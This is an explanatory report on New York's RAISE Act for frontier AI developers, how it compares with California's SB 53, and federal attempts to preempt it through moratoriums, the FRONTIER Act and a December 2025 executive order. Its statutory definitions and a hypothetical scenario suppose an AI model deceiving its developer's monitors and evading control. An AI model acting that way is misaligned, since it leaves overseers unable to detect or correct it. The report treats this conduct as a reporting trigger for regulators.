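# New York's RAISE Act and the federal push to preempt state AI laws

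## What does the RAISE Act require, and what would preemption do to it?

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. The Trump administration wants one national rule for AI instead, and since spring 2025 it and its allies in Congress have tried several times to block or displace such state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces that opposition to a worry that overregulation will chill AI development. Other states are targets too. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), lists California and Illinois as states with similar laws.

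New York is meanwhile preparing to enforce the act. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a team for AI cases, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Department of Financial Services has opened registration for the largest developers through a new office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), which administers the act.

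### Who has to do what

The act covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (single steps of arithmetic). Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, so it can push a model over the threshold. A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if its gross revenue, with affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. These definitions are in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), section 1420 of the state's General Business Law. The act doesn't cover companies that only use or build on someone else's model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It also applies only to models that someone develops,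 deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

Most of the duties hang on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

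- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage, and the definition does not cover the lawful activity of the federal government. It also does not cover biased hiring software, deepfakes or most other complaints about AI.

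Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need to provide only their website, a way to contact them, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far they involved outside evaluators. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

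Only large frontier developers have the heavier duty, which is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe in detail how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses third-party assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). It must also cover the risks of using the model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. Each company picks its own safety thresholds, since the state sets none, but failing to comply with its published framework is a violation. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

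The incident rules are in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), section 1422. A "critical safety incident" is any of these events:

- access to, alteration of or theft of model weights without authorization, if death or bodily injury results;
- actual harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

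Only the deception case can arise before anyone has suffered harm. The developer must report an incident to DIGIT within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large frontier developers must also send DIGIT a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless DIGIT agrees to another schedule.

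Section 1428, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the cost of administering the act. The statement must list the company's name, offices, contacts and any owner holding at least 5% of a private company or 50% of a public one. The company must renew it at least every two years. This requirement is the closest thing in the act to a license, although the section gives DIGIT no power to reject a company on safety grounds. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can charge a company $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or false information remains uncorrected, plus any unpaid fees.

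The attorney general enforces everything else and can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These caps are low, since $3 million is at most 0.6% of the annual revenue of any company that qualifies as large. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so it sets no fine for smaller ones that skip the required transparency report or 72-hour report. The act creates no private right of action, so nobody else can sue under it, but it doesn't affect people's rights under other laws.

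Section 1429 lets DIGIT write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements, so the list of duties may grow.

### Three dates and two texts

Much of the commentary on the RAISE Act describes an outdated version of the text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the June bill unchanged in December 2025.

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored that bill. *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025) announced its Senate passage on 12 June 2025. The bill's text, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), set out a tougher law. It forbade large developers to deploy any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones,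 and the attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction. The bill defined large developers by their spending on computing power rather than their revenue.

Hochul objected to what she called "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". New York customarily resolves such disagreements through a chapter amendment. The governor signs the original bill, and legislative leaders introduce a second one with the agreed changes, according to the policy-tracking firm MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul first proposed a near-verbatim copy of California's law, City & State (2025) reported, but legislators strengthened her proposal before she signed the bill on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws.

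Governor Hochul signed the chapter amendment on 27 March 2026. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, it repeals the original Article 44-B and replaces it. The new article drops the deployment ban, the injunctions and the larger fines. It keeps the 72-hour deadline, but fewer events trigger it. Under the June text, a theft of model weights counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm; now it counts only if someone is killed or injured. The amendment also added the transparency report, the disclosure statement, the duties on internal use and the office that became DIGIT.

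Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison, says the original RAISE Act included a yearly independent audit and whistleblower protections, but neither is in the bill that Hochul signed. Sources also give different effective dates. Counsel Stack's *Scope* (2026), a page in a legal database, gives 19 March 2026, which is 90 days after the December signing. If that date is right, the stricter original was in force for eight days before the amendment moved the date to 1 January 2027.

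### How it compares with California

The current article copies much of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), including its definition of catastrophic risk and both size thresholds. The table compares New York's current text with SB 53 as enacted, using the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| | New York (RAISE Act) | California (SB 53) |
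|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline when death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million per violation |
| Disclosure statement and fee | Yes | No |
| Broad rulemaking power for the regulator | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower rules specific to frontier AI | No | Yes |
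| Option to follow an approved federal incident-reporting rule | Yes | Yes |
| Clauses yielding to federal preemption and federal contracts | No | Yes |

California's SB 53 ends with two exceptions that the RAISE Act lacks. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The first exception adds little, because valid federal law displaces a state statute even without such a clause. The second matters more, because a developer with a conflicting federal contract can rely on the contract's terms in California but would need some other legal ground in New York.

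New York accepts federal compliance in place of its own rules only for incident reporting. DIGIT may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow instead of the state's reporting rule. This is roughly the reverse of preemption, because New York decides which federal standards to accept. The federal standard must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" New York's and must be intended to address catastrophic risk. Developers who follow it must still send DIGIT copies of their reports, and breaking it violates New York law. DIGIT must withdraw the designation if the standard stops qualifying. The designation doesn't change the requirements for the framework, the transparency report or the disclosure statement.

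### What preemption means

Preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which ranks the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. A federal agency's regulation can also preempt state law if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it. An unpassed bill or a White House policy paper cannot. An executive order can do so only if it is backed by a statute or one of the president's own constitutional powers, which is why Trump's December 2025 order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws rather than cancelling the laws itself. Last spring, Cooley advised AI companies to keep complying with both states' laws until Congress or the courts act.

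Preemption is *express* when a federal statute explicitly displaces state law. The dispute is then over which state laws the wording covers. Preemption is *implied* when the statute has no such wording but a court infers displacement, either because state and federal law conflict or because federal law controls the whole field. The laws can conflict because nobody could obey both, or because the state law interferes with what Congress was trying to do.

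Congress can write a preemption clause as a ceiling, which bars states from going beyond the federal rule, or as a floor, which displaces weaker state rules but lets stricter ones stand.

Suppose Congress required developers to report critical safety incidents to a federal agency within 15 days, the same deadline California sets. At 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027, a large frontier developer determines that its model has been deceiving the company's monitors in a way that counts as a critical safety incident. New York's deadline is 9 a.m. on 4 March, and the federal deadline is 16 March. The company reports to both governments on 10 March.

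If the federal rule is a ceiling, the company has done nothing wrong. New York cannot enforce its 72-hour deadline, and the attorney general cannot collect the penalty of up to $1 million that the company would otherwise risk for its six-day delay. The effect on the rest of the RAISE Act depends on how Congress defines the subject it preempts. A clause about incident deadlines would leave the framework, the disclosure statement and the fee in place, and the chapter amendment has a severability clause that preserves the rest of the law if a court strikes down one part. A clause about the safety of frontier models in general could preempt nearly all of the act. It could even displace California's matching 15-day rule, since some ceilings forbid any state rule on a subject, including one identical to the federal rule.

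If the federal rule is a floor, the 10 March report meets the federal deadline but breaks New York law, which required the company to file by 4 March. The federal deadline would override a state's 30-day deadline. The company could not use New York's federal option either, because 15 days is five times as long as 72 hours, and DIGIT would struggle to call that substantially equivalent.

Suppose Congress set the 15-day deadline but wrote nothing about state law. The company could obey both rules by reporting within 72 hours, so it could not argue that complying with both was impossible. It would have to persuade a court either that Congress chose 15 days to give developers time to investigate first and New York's deadline defeats that purpose, or that Congress meant to occupy the field, leaving no room for state rules. Either argument is harder to win than one based on an express preemption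 clause.

In this debate, a moratorium is a federal ban on enforcing state AI laws for a fixed number of years. It need not come with any federal duty. The RAISE Act would remain law during a moratorium, but New York could not penalize the company for reporting on 10 March or for never reporting.

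## What has Congress tried, and what would each bill do to the RAISE Act?

No federal statute yet preempts the RAISE Act. Congress came closest to passing one in the summer of 2025, with a moratorium that would have blocked the act before Governor Hochul signed it.

### The 2025 moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. Republicans were using reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. One provision, which had little to do with the budget, would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It made exceptions for criminal laws, laws that remove barriers to AI, and laws that treat AI like any other technology, but the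 RAISE Act fits none of these.

A few days before the vote, Letitia James and 39 other attorneys general, including Republicans, asked Congress to drop the moratorium, arguing that it would remove state protections without adding federal ones. Bores and Gounardes continued with their bill, and the State Senate passed it three weeks after the House vote. If the House text had become law with the rest of the tax bill on 4 July 2025, New York could not have enforced the RAISE Act until July 2035, eight and a half years after its current start date.

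The US Senate's reconciliation rules exclude provisions that don't affect spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of receiving money from the federal Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays states to extend internet access. New York could still have enforced its law if it gave up the money. Cruz said $500 million in new funding was at stake, while opponents argued that the wording could apply to the whole $42 billion program.

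Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the provision would block state laws that protect children and musicians. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to cut the period to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses, unless the law put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The exemptions wouldn't have covered the RAISE Act, which concerns neither subject. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and moved to strike the whole provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

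The vote count makes the Senate look far more hostile to preemption than it was. Without Blackburn, Cruz did not have the votes to save the provision, and a fight over it would have delayed a tax bill that Republicans wanted to finish that week. Even Cruz voted to strike it. Blackburn later drafted a national AI framework, which Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes as broader than a simple preemption measure. It would put a duty of care on AI developers and require safeguards for minors. She had objected to blocking state laws with nothing to replace them, which does not mean she thought states should regulate AI.

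### The defense bill and the White House framework

Republican leaders tried again that autumn, and by 17 November 2025 they were considering adding preemption to the defense bill (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Congress passes a defense bill every year, so members often attach unrelated measures that would struggle to pass alone. Trump backed the idea, demanding "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that the language would again have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws. James joined a second bipartisan letter from attorneys general opposing it. Congress left preemption out of the final bill, and Trump issued the December 2025 order instead.

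On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework listing its requests to Congress. One was to bar states from regulating AI development while leaving them their general powers over matters such as fraud and child protection. The next bill drew the same distinction between developing AI and using it.

### The June 2026 draft

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, the draft would replace state rules with federal ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists requirements on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification of frontier developers. Attitudes in Washington had changed since April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities.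 Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration spent months dismissing AI's national security risks before it began to take them seriously.

Section 121 of the draft would have imposed a three-year ban on state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. How much of the RAISE Act that covers depends on what counts as development. The duty to write a framework for assessing a model's dangers looks like regulation of development, but the duty to report an accident that happens months after release looks less like it. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) took the broad view and warned that the clause could preempt the frontier laws of all three states. Trahan's office gave a different example, a California law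 that makes companies publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Safety groups immediately attacked the clause. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He argued that states had spent two decades policing technology companies while Congress stalled. Bullock's objection is harder for the sponsors to dismiss because he considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed. He still judged that, as written, it was worse than no bill because its preemption was so broad.

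### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause. On 23 July they introduced the frontier-model part of their draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Section 9(b) of U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) forbids states to adopt or enforce any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- disclosure of information about catastrophic risks, such as safety policies and test results;
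- audits and other third-party checks on how developers handle those risks;
- reports to government about safety incidents.

Under Section 9(c), states may still apply general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases and use of AI. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, now backs the bill because of its narrower scope, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The privacy group EPIC still does not support it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025.

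The redraft made things worse for New York. Section 9 would leave most state AI laws in place, but it would preempt disclosure and incident reporting requirements, which are the core of the RAISE Act. None of the section's exceptions covers a law aimed at developers. The redraft also drops the three-year limit, so the preemption would be permanent.

In return for losing the RAISE Act, New York would get a fairly demanding federal law. The bill uses almost the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same computing threshold. Unlike New York's law, it would count theft of model weights as an incident even if nobody was hurt. Large developers would need an independent compliance audit every year. Penalties would run to $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general who opted in could sue for them, according to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If James opted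 in, she could seek larger penalties than the RAISE Act allows. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that nobody has under New York's current text. The bill's whistleblower protection has been dropped since June. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls it the best-designed part of the earlier draft.

The exchange has two gaps, and the first is in timing. Large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a federal framework and arrange an audit, but section 9 does not delay preemption to match. If preemption covers the RAISE Act, New York's framework requirement would lapse months before the federal one began.

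The second gap is that the federal bill would leave out some developers that New York covers. To count as large under the federal bill, a developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. Suppose a frontier developer earned $600 million last year and spent $700 million on AI over those three years. New York requires it to publish a framework, but the federal bill would not. The bill would also stop New York from requiring one, because section 9 protects every company that builds an AI model, including those that don't have to publish a federal framework. The federal test would cover some companies that New York's does not, such as a heavily funded laboratory with little revenue.

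### Does "new" include the RAISE Act?

The bill doesn't define "new", and the fate of the RAISE Act could turn on the word.

"New" may mean obligations that a state creates after the federal act passes, which is the more natural meaning of the word. Congress could have left it out if it wanted to displace every state obligation in these areas. On this reading, a federal law passed later in 2027 would not displace the RAISE Act's duties, because they begin on 1 January 2027.

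"New" could also mean additional to the federal obligations, whatever the date of the state law. The bill bars states from enforcing such requirements as well as adopting them, which is consistent with a clause meant to cover existing laws. The sponsors' summary is stronger evidence, because it describes the clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names those of California, New York and Illinois, all of which have already been enacted. *Congress moves at tech pace* accordingly treats the three as laws that the bill would displace.

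The second reading seems more likely to win, since the first would leave in place all three targets the sponsors named. But a summary from a sponsor's office is not part of the statute, and judges who put the text first would give it little weight, so New York would have a serious argument. Even if New York won, it could not expand the act, because any reporting duty that DIGIT later added by rule would be new under either reading.

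### The November proposals

On 19 November 2026 Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency from frontier developers, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs, a California Democrat, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, also wanted states to be able to set their own safeguards. The three released draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan also proposed revisions on 19 November that would turn the FRONTIER Act's preemption into a floor.

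The table compares the RAISE Act's main duties for large developers with four of these texts. The FRONTIER Act column is based on section 9(b) as introduced in July and on the assumption that "new" includes laws already enacted.

| RAISE Act duty | 2025 House moratorium (10 years) | June 2026 draft (3 years) | FRONTIER Act, section 9(b) (permanent) | November 2026 floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write and publish a safety framework | Blocked | Probably blocked | Blocked | Survives |
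| Follow the published framework | Blocked | Probably blocked | Unclear | Survives |
| Publish a transparency report at release | Blocked | Unclear | Blocked | Survives |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | Blocked | Unclear | Blocked | Survives unless weaker than the federal rule |
| Send DIGIT summaries of internal-use risks | Blocked | Unclear | Blocked | Survives |
| File a disclosure statement and pay the fee | Blocked | Unclear | Unclear | Survives |

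No court has interpreted any of these proposals, so every entry is an inference from the wording or, for the floor, from the sponsors' descriptions. DLA Piper's warning supports the June column and the sponsors' summary supports the FRONTIER column, but neither discusses the duties one by one.

The drafting of section 9(b) leaves two entries unclear. The clause covers disclosure of a company's safety policies, but following a policy is conduct, so New York could argue that it may still penalize a company for breaking its published promises. A company would reply that publishing a policy and following it are one duty, and that the state cannot enforce half of it when Congress has removed the other half. The other unclear entry is the disclosure statement, which lists offices and owners and contains nothing about catastrophic risk, so the clause may not cover it. Section 9 mentions registration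 as a condition of developing a model, but only in its definition of third-party auditing.

New York's general ban on deceptive business practices could cover part of what preemption would remove. The ban applies to all industries, and section 9(c) preserves laws of that kind. James could probably still sue a developer that misled its customers about safety, but she could not make a developer publish anything.

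### What can pass now?

None of these bills is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced and has not had a vote since. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on their own draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will expire. The annual defense bill remains the obvious vehicle for a last attempt this month.

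Democrats will then control both chambers, as *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes. The piece expects the state patchwork to outlast the change but sees a federal standard as possible. Republicans won't be able to pass a moratorium alone, and Democrats will have difficulty passing a floor without them because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump, who wants a single national standard, can veto them. Even before the election, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued that preemption would need support from both parties. A deal would probably have to give Republicans some uniformity and Democrats stronger federal duties. The FRONTIER Act was already an attempt at that bargain, so New York can't assume that a Democratic Congress will leave the RAISE Act alone.

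### How much of a patchwork is there?

Supporters of preemption argue that 50 sets of rules would force developers to spend money on lawyers instead of research, and that the largest states would end up setting national policy. In November 2025, Trump added that China would catch up if the states kept regulating. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors make a milder case. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, backed the bill as a uniform standard "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

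For frontier safety, though, the patchwork consists of three similar state laws, in California, New York and Illinois. AEI describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York rewrote its act to match much of California's, and the FRONTIER Act borrows the same basic definitions. Where New York and California differ, as on reporting deadlines, a company can usually satisfy both by following the stricter rule.

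The remaining differences, such as New York's disclosure statement and California's whistleblower rules, do burden companies. A company also has to check each incident against more than one legal definition while its engineers are busy responding to it. The stronger worry is that DIGIT can write further rules and other states can pass their own laws, and nothing obliges any of them to keep their rules close to California's.

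The argument about China is weak against the RAISE Act, which doesn't limit how large a model a company may train and no longer forbids the release of one on safety grounds. The paperwork is a small expense for the large companies that carry the act's heavier duties. A Chinese developer that exceeded the thresholds and offered its model in New York would owe the same reports as an American one, although James would find it harder to collect a penalty from it.

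As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would preempt the three state AI laws that are most alike. State laws on hiring software, chatbots and children's safety vary much more, but Section 9(c) mostly leaves them in place. The bill would therefore keep much of the variation that its supporters complain about.

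## What did the December 2025 executive order set in motion, and how did New York respond?

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to act against state AI laws until Congress passes a national standard. The order relies on lawsuits, grant money, agency proceedings and a request for legislation. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), does not ban states from enforcing their AI laws, although StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) describes the order as "banning states from enforcing" them.

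The table lists the executive order's main instructions. The entries for late work come from Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), which reviewed the agencies' progress on 24 April.

| Section | Who had to act | Task | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Justice Department | Create the AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | Done on 9 January |
| 4 | Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Missing on 24 April |
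| 5(a) | Commerce Department | Set AI conditions for leftover BEAD money | 11 March 2026 | Missing on 24 April |
| 6 | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Not yet due on 24 April |
| 7 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal law overrides state rules on AI outputs | 11 March 2026 | Missing on 24 April |
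| 8 | White House advisers | Recommend legislation to Congress | None | Published on 20 March |

In April a White House official promised more progress in the following weeks and months, and the FTC expected to publish its statement "very soon". Two later accounts of the order, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) and StateScoop's November article, don't mention a Commerce list, which is weak evidence that Commerce still hasn't published one.

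The White House was meanwhile pressing legislators in Republican-led states to change AI bills it disliked, which Axios called a "whack-a-mole approach". This was unlikely to work in New York, where Democrats run the state government. The order did not stop other states from regulating AI either, and by June they were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

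### Could the order reach the RAISE Act?

Several of the order's measures depend on a list that Commerce has not yet published. A state on it would lose access to the leftover BEAD money, and the FCC's deadline starts running when Commerce publishes the list. Commerce must also use it to refer laws to the AI Litigation Task Force, although the task force can sue without a referral and on any legal ground. The Justice Department has since joined a case against Colorado's AI law, but it has not sued New York over the RAISE Act.

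The order singles out only one state law, Colorado's. But Commerce must list, at a minimum, laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution. The RAISE Act doesn't regulate what models tell their users, but it does compel disclosure, so Commerce could try to list it in the second category.

On 19 February 2026, two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, urged the Commerce Secretary to include the act. In their letter (Evans, 2026), they objected to its "mandatory annual audits" and broad liability provisions, and argued that its reach made New York a "de facto national regulator". S&P Global reported that the letter added New York to a set of likely targets that already included Colorado's law and an Illinois biometric privacy law.

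The letter's complaint about audits was wrong because it relied on an early version of the bill. Its point about reach is stronger, since a company normally offers the same model in New York as in Ohio, and everyone can read a safety framework published for New York's attorney general.

Of the order's instructions, the one to the FCC is the most relevant to the RAISE Act, because it concerns a federal "reporting and disclosure standard" that would preempt conflicting state laws. It is also the slowest, since the commission only has to open a proceeding on *whether* to adopt a standard. The FCC also has no clear power over AI developers, because its governing statute is about communications by wire and radio. The instruction to the FTC mostly does not apply to New York's act, since it concerns laws on AI outputs.

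Section 8 required the White House advisers to draft a legislative framework preempting state laws that conflict with the order's policy. The framework was to leave in place states' otherwise lawful rules on child safety, AI computing and data center infrastructure, and their own purchases and use of AI. Frontier safety is not on that list, though the White House could have added it, because the section also allows for "other topics as shall be determined". In the four-page framework published in March, the White House instead asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development.

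### What could New York lose?

In 2025 the Commerce Department made states in the BEAD program choose cheaper ways to connect homes, which left some money unspent. The order would deny this money, which it calls "non-deployment funds", to any state with a law on the Commerce list. New York's entire BEAD allocation was about $665 million, but part of that pays for building networks, so the sum at risk is smaller. Even the whole allocation is only about a quarter of one percent of the state's $254 billion budget for the 2026 fiscal year.

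Section 5(b) could cost more. It requires every agency to review its discretionary grants, which officials award by choice and not by a statutory formula. Agencies must consider whether they can refuse these grants to states with conflicting AI laws unless the states sign a binding agreement not to enforce those laws while the grant lasts. For New York, signing would amount to a contractual moratorium on enforcement. Medicaid and most highway money follow formulas, so this clause doesn't threaten them.

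Congress may attach conditions to the money it gives states, within limits that the Supreme Court set out in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). A condition must be clear enough for a state to know what it is accepting, must relate to the purpose of the spending, and must not require the state to do anything unconstitutional. The financial pressure also must not amount to compulsion. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the court held that Congress had crossed that line by threatening states that declined to expand Medicaid with the loss of all their existing Medicaid money, which made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget. New York could not make a similar argument about BEAD.

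New York would have a better case on notice and authority. States joined BEAD under a 2021 statute that doesn't mention AI laws, and the Supreme Court warned in *NFIB* against surprising states with new conditions after they have accepted a program. The condition also raises a separation-of-powers problem, because Congress holds the power to set conditions and an agency can impose only those a statute authorizes. The Senate removed a BEAD condition of this kind from the tax bill in July 2025. Courts treat failed proposals as weak evidence of what an existing statute means, but New York could fairly ask why Cruz needed a new provision if Commerce already had the power.

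The Commerce Department would reply that the BEAD statute gives it discretion over how states use leftover money. The order also requires the department to describe how fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband networks, which would help it argue that the condition is related to the funding. That link is weak for the RAISE Act, since it is hard to see how requiring AI laboratories to report incidents within 72 hours would slow broadband construction in rural New York.

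The order imposes the BEAD restriction only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", so a court could narrow the restriction without striking down the order. If New York lost such a case, it would lose only money, and Attorney General James could still enforce the whole RAISE Act.

### From the leaked draft to the signing

The dispute began before Trump signed the order. A draft leaked in November 2025 already included the task force and the funding threats. Assembly Member Bores supported a national AI policy but argued that states could respond faster to new risks.

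That same week Bores, who was running for a US House seat in Manhattan, became the first target of Leading the Future, a super PAC that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The group had started that August with more than $100 million in commitments, and its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its leaders described the RAISE Act as part of a patchwork of state laws that would slow American companies and help China. Bores replied that he appreciated how straightforward they were being and would forward their message to his constituents.

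The ads that followed had less to do with AI and focused on Bores's former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the federal immigration authorities, even though one of the super PAC's donors, Joe Lonsdale, had co-founded Palantir. Bores said he had left the company over its immigration work. The AI industry was divided over his candidacy. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favors AI regulation, and an affiliated super PAC bought ads supporting him.

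Hochul signed the act on 19 December, eight days after the order. She called it a "strong and sensible standard for frontier AI safety", CIO Dive reported, and said it built on California's framework to create a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind. This answered the patchwork argument, because companies would have less reason to complain about 50 different regimes if the two states most important to the industry imposed nearly the same requirements.

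The sponsors were more combative. State Senator Gounardes accused "big tech oligarchs" of putting profits ahead of safety, and Bores predicted "a national fight", according to News-Photos-Features' *In Defiance of Trump EO, NYS Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Regulating AI*.

### Too weak, or out of line?

Many of the bill's supporters thought Hochul had given away too much. More than 150 parents had written to her in mid-December asking her to sign the June text without changes. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reported that she proposed scaling the bill back after lobbying from the technology industry.

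These critics are right about the text, since the amendments dropped the deployment ban and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. In return, Hochul got a law that is easier to defend. AEI, which tends to oppose heavy regulation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But the concessions did not end opposition in Washington. Evans and Langworthy attacked the act two months after the deal, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors later named it as a target of their bill.

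The opposite complaint is that New York is obstructing a legitimate national policy. In September 2026 a White House official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy" at the expense of American dominance in the field. This complaint has democratic merit, because AI development affects national security and the whole country's economy, and voters in Texas have no say in what the New York legislature requires of a Texas company.

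It is, however, an argument for Congress to pass a law. The policy in Trump's order binds the agencies under him, and by the time Hochul signed, Congress had declined twice in six months to enact that policy. "Defiance" is a fair description of the signing's politics, but it is legally misleading because New York broke no federal rule by legislating against the policy.

Hochul has overstated her side too. In September she called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions", although the FRONTIER Act, which Congress had not voted on, was already before the House.

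### Getting ready to enforce

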